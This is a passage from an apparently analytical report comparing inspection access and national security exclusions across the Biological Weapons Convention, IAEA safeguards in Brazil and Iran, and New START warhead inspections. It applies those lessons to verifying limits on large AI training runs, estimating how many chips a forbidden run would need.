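where each $r$ is how many times likelier a clue is at a weapons site than at an innocent one. Suppose inspectors begin with a 10 per cent suspicion and could find five clues, each twice as likely at a weapons site. If they find all five, their suspicion rises to 78 per cent. If the host's restrictions hide three of them, it rises only to 31 per cent. With one clue that was 32 times likelier at a weapons site, the host could hide all the others and the inspectors would still reach 78 per cent.

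Each restriction therefore reduces certainty more at a site where no single finding can settle the question, and the same may be true of AI chips that serve both civilian and military projects. Companies also want to keep some of the clues secret. Production capacity, for example, is one of the best checks on a plant's stated purpose, and it was one of the first things Mahley wanted to keep from visitors.

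### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The convention's members have since returned to the subject in a working group. The group set aside two days of its August 2025 session for compliance and verification, according to CBW Events (2025). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain in the speech what information the system would use or who would run it.

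Software could compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, and might find mismatches that human analysts would miss. But it would need reliable information from governments, and the compulsory declarations in the 2001 draft would have supplied some of it. The software could also make Mahley's second complaint more serious. Daley warns that systems that detect forbidden activity can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state handed it over.

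Negotiations remain slow. In talks under a Brazilian chair on how to review new science, members accepted all of one paragraph except the words "by consensus", which would let one country block the rest, according to a United Nations transcript. In August 2026, nearly a year after Trump's speech, the convention still had no standing verification system.

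## Brazil and Iran: other states restrict inspectors' access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Brazil and Iran from having nuclear weapons, and neither has the security exclusion that the United States negotiated with the IAEA. Both have still denied inspectors access that the agency requested. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at a new uranium plant behind panels, and reached a compromise with the agency later that year. Iran has resisted visits to military sites, and since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

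### What the rules allow

*States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) explains that a non-nuclear state's basic safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol both let the IAEA enter military facilities. Under a protocol, the agency can ask to visit any location in the country on 24 hours' notice. If the government refuses, the director general can call for a special inspection, which may need the approval of the IAEA's board.

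Such a state may use managed access on the grounds in Article 7 of the protocol, but it has no national security exclusion. Read strictly, those grounds do not include protecting an ordinary military secret such as a radar, though inspectors looking for uranium would have little reason to object if the state put a cover over one.

Under their protocols, Russia and China send the IAEA reports but receive no visits from inspectors, so neither protocol needs managed access. According to NTI, the reports cover their nuclear trade with non-nuclear states and their joint work with them on nuclear fuel. Russia's reports reveal little about Russia itself, but they help the IAEA check the other country. If Russia reports a sale and the buyer does not, the IAEA has reason to question the buyer.

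### The panels at Resende

Brazil's Resende plant uses centrifuges designed by the country's navy to enrich uranium for power reactors. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. Groups of them, called cascades, can enrich uranium to the few per cent that a power station needs or the roughly 90 per cent that a bomb needs.

Brazil said that its machines used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that this gave it a commercial advantage worth protecting. *Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, reports that some critics replied that Urenco, a European enrichment company, had tried the same idea and dropped it as inefficient.

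When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil confined them to the area around the plant and let them monitor uranium arriving and leaving. The IAEA also wanted to see the centrifuges, which its spokesperson said was necessary to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* notes that the agency made similar requests elsewhere, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge plants. The dispute was partly about time, as Brazil reportedly feared that two hours would not be long enough to cover the secret parts before inspectors entered.

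In October Brazil showed three inspectors the pipes and valves but kept the other components behind panels. On 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that he said it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets. The compromise apparently let Brazil cover the bearings in the first of four planned modules but required it to redesign the casings for the later ones. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance and seals or similar controls where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

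### What inspectors could still measure

Inspectors can check an enrichment plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse, by comparing what goes in with what comes out. If a plant takes in a mass $F$ of uranium and produces a mass $P$ of enriched uranium and $W$ of depleted waste, then

$$F=P+W \qquad\text{and}\qquad F\,x_F=P\,x_P+W\,x_W,$$

where each $x$ is the share of uranium-235. Suppose the plant turns natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into fuel at 4 per cent and leaves waste at 0.3 per cent. Each kilogram of fuel then requires about nine kilograms of natural uranium and leaves eight of waste. If inspectors find only 900 grams of fuel for every nine kilograms of natural uranium, they know that something is wrong, and they do not need to see a bearing to find out.

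Seeing the pipes and valves gives inspectors another check. An operator who wanted bomb-grade uranium might reconnect the cascades, and inspectors would have a chance of noticing.

The panels made it harder to judge how much uranium the plant could process. Squassoni and Fite report that critics fault centrifuge inspections in general because the IAEA does not verify how much work each machine can do. An operator can therefore understate a plant's capacity and use the surplus to enrich undeclared uranium. If that uranium enters and leaves through connections the inspectors don't know about, the declared figures still balance. Brazil claimed that its equipment was up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier designs, which inspectors could allow for but not easily check. If they had assumed ordinary machines, a plant with that advantage could have finished its declared work in 77 per cent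 of the time and used the rest for undeclared enrichment.

The panels also left the origin of the design uncertain, and there were persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding technology it had covertly obtained from Germany or Pakistan. Critics were also suspicious because Brazil's military had run a secret bomb programme in the 1980s. Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that the panels had to be judged in light of that programme, and that the IAEA had long protected commercial secrets. Some observers estimated that the plant could make enough material for six bombs a year, which Brazil angrily denied.

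On balance the compromise was reasonable. Inspectors could still take the measurements that mattered most, IAEA officials were reportedly confident in the arrangement, and Squassoni and Fite saw no evidence that Brazil wanted a weapon. But the agency settled for less than its spokesperson had said it needed. The remaining risk was easier to accept because few governments thought Brazil was cheating.

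### Whether Brazil followed the American example

Brazil defended the panels on commercial grounds, which the rules for non-nuclear states recognise. There is no sign that it cited American practice in that dispute.

Squassoni and Fite report Brazilian comments that any Additional Protocol Brazil signed would contain a national security exclusion and managed access similar to those of the United States. A leaked American embassy cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes Brazilian officials questioning a visiting US delegation in detail about how the United States interpreted and used the exclusion. So Brazilian officials had studied the American text, and at least some seem to have wanted the same terms, although Brazil was not entitled to them as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

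Brazil's ambassador in Washington, Roberto Abdenur, asked for recognition of a "special situation" because his country had given up a weapons programme. Another Brazilian diplomat said that an open democracy with a good record did not need the protocol's wider inspections. By October 2024 Brazil had not begun negotiating a protocol. The American exclusion can't be the only reason for Brazil's reluctance, because Abdenur also objected in principle to making the protocol a standard for everyone.

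US officials did not want anyone to generalise from Resende. A State Department spokesman said that "nobody should confuse" Brazil with Iran or North Korea, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did not expect the arrangement to give either country more bargaining power.

### Parchin and the 2015 samples

Parchin is a military complex about 30 kilometres south-east of Tehran. Western intelligence has suggested that more than two decades ago Iran carried out tests there relevant to detonating a nuclear bomb, according to The Jerusalem Post. Inspectors visited some of its buildings in 2005 and found nothing unusual. The IAEA later received information about a chamber for explosive tests in a building it had not seen, and in early 2012 it asked to go there. Iran refused. Over the next three years, satellite images showed demolition and earth-moving around the building.

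In May 2015 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, said his country would allow no inspection of its military sites. Iran's safeguards agreement does not exempt military sites, but Iran had a narrower legal argument. It had signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and had stopped applying it in 2006. Without the protocol, the IAEA had no routine way to demand a visit to an undeclared building.

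The nuclear deal that Iran reached with six powers in July 2015 did not exempt military sites either. If the IAEA had concerns about an undeclared location, Iran had up to 24 days to resolve them or give inspectors access. Requests for access were not to be aimed at interfering with military activities. Under a separate, confidential arrangement for the military site at Parchin, Iranian technicians wiped surfaces in a building there themselves and gave the samples to the agency.

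Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, said he could think of no similar concession to any other country. Yukiya Amano, then the director general, defended the procedure as consistent with the agency's standards and said it could vouch for the samples. If the IAEA chooses the spots, supplies the cloths and watches the work on camera, it may not matter much who takes the samples. But the arrangement was secret, so outsiders could not check that it met those conditions. An Iranian spokesman also said that no inspectors had been present.

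In December 2015 the IAEA reported that the samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said that the evidence did not support Iran's account of what the building was for, and that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. Inspectors probably lost more evidence to the delay than to the sampling method. The building stayed closed to them for more than three years, compared with up to four and a half days for a suspect chemical site facing a challenge inspection.

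Parchin remains a concern. *Imagery Update* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso 2026) describes a new building there, Taleghan 2, that Iran had almost finished encasing in concrete by January 2026. The paper interprets the concrete as a sign of the building's strategic importance, but satellite images cannot show what the building is for.

### Access to Iranian sites in late 2026

Iran resumed applying its Additional Protocol during the nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions. Inspectors have lost access in stages since then.

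| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared nuclear facilities, and other locations under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but no complementary access |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Some undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones |
| Since the strikes of 28 February 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

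Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 13 that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Three of these are reactor units at Bushehr, where inspectors went in June and September 2026. War damage does not explain why inspectors cannot visit the other ten unaffected facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors' return.

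The most serious gap is that inspectors have been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since the June 2025 attacks. Such material is a short step from weapons grade, and inspectors should normally check it every month. The stock could be enough for ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The IAEA has seen regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of its highly enriched uranium. It does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about that plant just before the war, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began.

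Diplomacy has so far failed to reopen the sites. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending their war in June 2026. The head of the IAEA said the memorandum required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In November Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack again.

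Iran has reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. Inspectors would have to learn the location to verify the material, and the countries that most want to know it have bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption in inspections reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between verification and security in Iraq, but Iran certainly has the material that inspectors are looking for.

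In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". The wording resembles the American exclusion, but in the passages the IAEA quotes, Iran cites the attacks and the threat of more, not any American precedent. Iran had also made cooperation depend on its Supreme National Security Council, CFJC Today reported in November 2025. In effect, the council now decides what inspectors may see, much as US agencies do for American sites.

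Unlike the United States, Iran has no national security exclusion, so keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites counts against it, although they still have not got in. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and has told Iran that without reports and access it cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone missing. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had already found Iran in breach of the agreement over undeclared material and activities.

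### The same carve-out in distrusted hands

Brazil's panels would be harder to accept in Iran. Suppose inspections with the panels in place would expose cheating 80 per cent of the time. A clean inspection would then lower a government's suspicion that Brazil is cheating from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, but a 40 per cent suspicion of Iran would fall only to almost 12 per cent. Negotiators could make up some of the difference with more cameras or wider access to the uranium mines and conversion plants that undeclared gas would have to come from. Managed access can therefore still work in a less trusted country, but it requires more monitoring.

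A national security exclusion gives inspectors nothing to measure in place of what the state withholds. Iran, unlike the United States, could use one to hide a forbidden bomb programme.

Negotiators could give different countries different rules, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but they would need to know which countries will deserve trust, and for how long. Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974, when the Shah, an American ally, ruled the country. If negotiators had given Iran a security exclusion then, the Islamic Republic would have inherited it five years later.

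## New START: inspections inside nuclear weapons bases

The United States kept IAEA inspectors away from its nuclear weapons work, but under New START it let Russian inspectors visit bases where its missiles stood ready to launch and count the warheads, from 2011 to 2020. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting those on missiles in their launchers plus one for each heavy bomber. An exclusion for weapons sites, like the one in the IAEA agreements, would have kept inspectors from counting these warheads.

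The two governments reached this kind of access in stages. After Washington dropped its demand for missile inspections at any location, the 1987 missile treaty put resident inspectors at Votkinsk and at the Hercules plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the Americans at Votkinsk watched every truck that left the gate. They had reason to, because the plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20.

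START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, kept resident inspectors. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, they could confirm the number and type of missiles leaving a plant and check that no undeclared missiles left. Baker points out that the two governments had tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. New START dropped the resident inspectors. By then Russia no longer had inspectors at an American plant and regarded the American presence at Votkinsk as one-sided.

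### From notice to a warhead count

Inspections at bases with deployed missiles followed detailed rules, most of them in the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*:

1. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice of its team's arrival at an agreed airport, without naming the base.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base. The host then had one hour to freeze it. No missile could leave, nor could any closed vehicle large enough to hold one. Submarines stayed where they were, and crews could not start adding or removing warheads.
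3. The host brought the team to the base within 24 hours and told it how many warheads each deployed missile there carried.
4. The team chose one missile. If it was in a silo, inspectors confirmed the location with a satellite receiver and watched the crew open the door, normally from no more than 50 metres away.
5. The host could prepare the front section, which holds the warheads, out of the inspectors' sight. If it used an enclosed room, inspectors first checked that the room held no other warheads, then watched or sealed the exits.
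6. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered warheads from no more than five metres away. Inspectors could then check that nobody had left a warhead elsewhere in the room.

The host knew more than a day ahead that inspectors were coming, but not which base they would inspect. To be sure of hiding extra warheads, it would have had to remove them from every base the team might choose. Once the team had named a base, the host had an hour before the freeze, whereas a host can have a full day at an undeclared chemical site.

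Inspectors counted reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host could put a hard or soft cover over each one to hide its exact shape, as long as inspectors could still count them. Inspectors could measure hard covers before the host fitted them. The covers hid almost nothing that mattered to the warhead limit, whereas covering equipment at a chemical plant may hide a clue to what the plant makes.

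Even so, a cover could cause a dispute if it was big enough to hide a second warhead. A START I document published by the U.S. Defense Department describes the 229-centimetre-long cover for the SS-25. The two sides kept the cover, but Russia was to allow extra measurements, visual checks and seals to confirm that the crew had installed it in the agreed way.

The host also had to satisfy inspectors about any object on the missile that it declared non-nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so. For an object taken off the missile, the crew first measured background radiation twice and averaged the results. If that average was $b$ counts, the object passed as non-nuclear when its own average reading was no higher than

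$$b+4\sqrt{b}.$$

With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. If the readings varied only by chance, the 40-count margin equalled four standard deviations, so a non-nuclear object would fail about three times in 100,000. The crew used the detector only on objects it had declared non-nuclear and could shield the detector from the real warheads, so inspectors never measured a warhead's radiation.

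### What ten missiles a year could reveal

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as those storing missiles. START I had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one base inspection under the new treaty could gather information that had required two inspections under START I. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

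The two sides had carried out 328 inspections by the time inspections stopped in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Four took place in 2020. The total equals nine years of full quotas for both sides plus those four.

The quota probably helps explain why these inspections became routine while no chemical challenge inspection is known to have taken place. Requesting a New START inspection did not imply an accusation, and a country that skipped one gave up information it was entitled to. Hosts also became practised at receiving inspectors, and each side knew the other would soon ask for the same access.

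Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it could deter large-scale cheating. A host that had secretly loaded extra warheads had to admit them when it declared what each missile carried, or lie and hope that inspectors chose a different missile. If a share $q$ of its missiles carried undeclared warheads and inspectors chose at random, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ inspections would be about

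$$P=1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a country had 400 deployed missiles and had put one extra warhead on 40 of them, ten inspections in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of exposing it. If it had altered only four missiles, the chance would be about 10 per cent, but four extra warheads would hardly matter against a limit of 1,550. Adding 400 might matter, but the country would have to alter a large share of its missiles to do so.

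Edward Warner, who represented the Defense Secretary in the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other had a significant ability to uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of New START, START I or the 1987 missile treaty. That is a good record, though violations that never came to light would be missing from it.

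### Checking a warhead without revealing its design

New START inspectors did not have to confirm that a covered cone contained a real warhead. A country trying to stay under a limit has no reason to pass off dummies as warheads, because each dummy would count toward the limit.

If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, a country could cheat by handing over a dummy and keeping the real weapon. Radiation measurements could expose the dummy, but they could also reveal how a real warhead works. An information barrier is meant to solve this problem by taking the measurement inside a sealed device and showing inspectors only whether the object passed.

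Britain and Norway began working on how to verify warhead dismantlement in 2007. Because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could not practise on a British warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors followed the mock weapon through its dismantlement using seals, cameras and a jointly developed information barrier that measured gamma rays.

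The exercise suggested that inspectors could follow an object through sensitive rooms without learning its secrets. It did not show that they could recognise a real warhead at the start, and cobalt is much easier to identify than the plutonium in a weapon. Both sides also have to trust the device. The inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to pass a dummy warhead, and the host may fear that it secretly stores the measurement.

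In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that does not record the secret. It uses ideas from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Proposals for cryptographic checks on AI chips use similar ideas.

Their method compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a grid of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host loads each detector beforehand with the negative of that picture. If a genuine warhead lets an average of $m_i$ neutrons through to detector $i$, the host preloads it with an average of $N-m_i$, and the expected total is

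$$(N-m_i)+m_i=N.$$

Every detector then shows about the same number, whatever the warhead looks like inside. The preloads must vary randomly the way neutron counts do, or the pattern of noise could reveal the design. If $N$ is 5,000, totals would typically vary by about 71 counts, so a dummy that let 300 extra neutrons through to one detector would stand out.

A dishonest host could prepare a false negative to match its dummy. To guard against this, the host prepares one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the warhead under test, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which warhead. A host using one false set has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97 per cent chance of being caught at least once in five rounds.

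Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tested the physics in 2016 with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. They arranged the cubes in a reference pattern, then in other patterns, and sent neutrons through each. Preloaded detectors distinguished the other patterns from the reference pattern without producing a picture of the reference pattern.

The experiment used no warhead, plutonium or uranium. It also left open how inspectors would obtain a genuine reference warhead. They might take one from a missile chosen at random on an active base, as New START inspectors chose missiles, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. If a crew accidentally placed a real warhead slightly out of line, the negative would no longer cancel the picture, and part of the secret could show.

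### Two parties with similar arsenals

New START worked partly because it had only two members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties and found that two-country agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Agreements with more members used an international body's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. If every member inspected every other, two countries would need two inspection arrangements, ten would need 90, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need more than 37,000.

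Each country also exposed similar things to the other's inspectors. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when one side announced an inspection, the other would follow about a day later. An American official who wanted tighter covers or shorter viewing times had to expect Russia to claim the same, so each side had a reason not to demand too much protection.

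New START was easier to verify because missiles, silos and submarines are large and satellites can find many of them. The treaty could therefore limit inspections to listed facilities, and it did not let inspectors search an unlisted factory or laboratory. At the bases, inspectors could count the covered cones on a missile to learn how many warheads it carried, which is more direct evidence than any single clue at a biological site.

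### How the inspections ended

The two governments halted inspections in spring 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They kept exchanging data and notifications. At the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* described these exchanges as adequate when combined with satellites and other remote monitoring.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Russia blamed the United States for trying to restart inspections on conditions that ignored "existing realities". Russia complained that Western sanctions made it harder for its own inspectors to travel, so they no longer had equal access.

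Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) cited a New START clause that let a party temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional cases. Russia applied the exemption to every facility that American inspectors could visit. The two countries had a joint commission for such disputes, but the Arms Control Association reported that Russia called off the commission's November meeting.

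Narrowing the clause would probably not have saved the inspections, because Russia soon stopped relying on it and formally suspended the treaty on 28 February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Putin said that Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. Neither condition concerned what inspectors could see. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) did later cite problems with how the treaty was working, but alongside wider political complaints.

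The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It withheld its own data from March 2023, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and stopped hosting Russian inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). The access rules had worked for nine years, but they failed once the two governments no longer wanted the wider bargain.

Without inspections, the U.S. State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024, according to its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. Satellites and other remote methods could apparently rule out a large excess but not a small one. Inspections might also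 have missed a small excess, and the department acknowledged that they would not have removed all uncertainty.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so keeping the inspections would have required a new agreement. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits if the United States did the same. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that President Trump did not respond.

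Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Equal inspection rights would expose China more than the other two, because a country with fewer missiles has more to lose if a rival learns where they are. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

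Kimball suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers start by freezing the number of launchers for their long-range weapons. Each country could use its own intelligence to check the others, so the freeze would need no inspectors on bases. But it would not stop a country from putting more warheads on its existing missiles.

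## National security exclusions in AI agreements

The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national security, defence and most research. The treaty has no inspectors, so these exclusions do not weaken any inspections. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the training of powerful AI systems would depend on inspection, and a similar exclusion could let either country hide activity that the agreement banned.

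### What the Council of Europe's convention leaves out

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It let non-members, including the United States, take part in the talks. The convention obliges governments to make sure that their own use of AI, and that of companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) contains three carve-outs:

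- A country need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions.
- The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
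- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report narrows the security exclusion a little. The exclusion covers work by anyone, including a company working for an intelligence agency, but only insofar as the work protects national security. If an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same system, the hospital's use stays under the convention. The defence exclusion repeats a phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence matters.

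The "related to" test in the Council of Europe convention is looser than Article 1.b of the US agreement with the IAEA, which requires "direct" national security significance. The looser wording matters less here because nobody visits member countries to check compliance. Under the convention's final chapters, each country reports to a conference of the members within two years of joining and sets up its own oversight body.

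The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, made in May 2026 by the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member.

### Why Washington argued against the exclusion

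In the chemical and nuclear cases, the United States wanted to protect its own secrets. But in these talks, American officials argued that the convention should cover national security, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations. Any country can apply to join once the convention is in force, so they reasoned that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, should not be able to join and then exempt its worst practices.

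The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, could not agree to include national security in the convention because those governments had given it no mandate to do so. They had just insisted on excluding military, defence and national security uses from the AI Act, the EU's own law on AI. The United States eventually gave way.

The absence of inspectors probably influenced Washington's position. Covering national security would have committed the United States to principles it believed it already followed, without requiring it to admit foreign inspectors to its facilities.

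American negotiators were much less flexible about private companies. At a meeting in January 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the convention covered private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. Under the compromise, each country must address the risks from private AI, either by applying the convention's rules or by taking other measures. An agreement on training could not leave companies out so easily, because they train the most advanced systems.

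Critics objected to both compromises. In an open letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, dozens of organisations called on negotiators to reject "blanket exemptions" for security and defence. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) collected similar objections for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. Human rights treaties already let governments restrict some rights to protect national security if each restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and the critics wanted the same test for AI. One group added that the convention creates no new rights, so a government that already respects human rights would lose nothing by applying it to its security services.

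Her committee proposed limiting the exclusion to activities "necessary to protect" national security or defence, and deleting the separate defence clause. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe backed a narrower exclusion, but the final text kept the wording "related to" and both clauses.

The negotiators had reasons for refusing. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and a flexible text could attract more countries. They could also point out that human rights law still applies to whatever the convention excludes. That argument would not apply to an agreement on AI training, because no other treaty would limit the training that a government excluded.

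The research exclusion would be even more damaging there. Developers train a system before releasing it, so a clause exempting unreleased systems would exempt nearly all training.

### What Article 1.b would cover in an AI agreement

Suppose the United States and China banned any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Training adjusts an AI model's internal settings using huge amounts of data, and FLOP (floating-point operations) measure how much arithmetic this takes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training above the same level. Suppose also that each government could exclude activities of direct national security significance, along with associated locations and information, and that nobody else could question its decision.

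Classified clouds would have the strongest claim to an exclusion. These are data centres that companies run for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on separate, secure networks. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government, which would add about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and less restricted government clouds.

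Defence contracts would extend the exclusion to commercial data centres. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies can train one model and adapt it for many customers. The Council of Europe separates a spy agency's use of a system from a hospital's, but nobody can divide the training this way when a single run produces the model both use. The US government could plausibly call the whole run "associated" with defence work.

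The exclusion might also cover private data centres on government land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for such centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which both do nuclear weapons work. IAEA inspectors have entered storage vaults at both sites, so inspectors could probably visit a data centre there without seeing anything nuclear. Security officials might still find it simpler to exclude the whole site.

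Company research would be the hardest category to limit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms, and the companies had told the US government about the findings before announcing them. An official could have a good-faith reason to keep foreign inspectors away from such a model.

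In 2004, Linton Brooks promised that agencies would not use the nuclear exclusion for convenience. His promise was believable because most American nuclear power stations have nothing to do with weapons. Officials would struggle to give the same reassurance about advanced AI, since almost any leading model has military uses.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Whether an excluded site could hold a forbidden training run depends mainly on how many AI chips it has. The number needed is

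$$n=\frac{C}{s\,u\,t},$$

where $C$ is the size of the run in FLOP, $s$ is the speed of one chip, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it completes about $3.1\times10^{21}$ operations in 90 days. A $10^{26}$ run would therefore need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days, and a $10^{24}$ run about 320.

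Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The costs below are based on that price.

| Size of run | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run | Cost of chips for the 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 320 | 80 | $10 million |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | $100 million |
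| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 32,000 | 7,900 | $1 billion |

The US government already has a classified machine large enough for the biggest of these runs. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in AI. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about 66 days.

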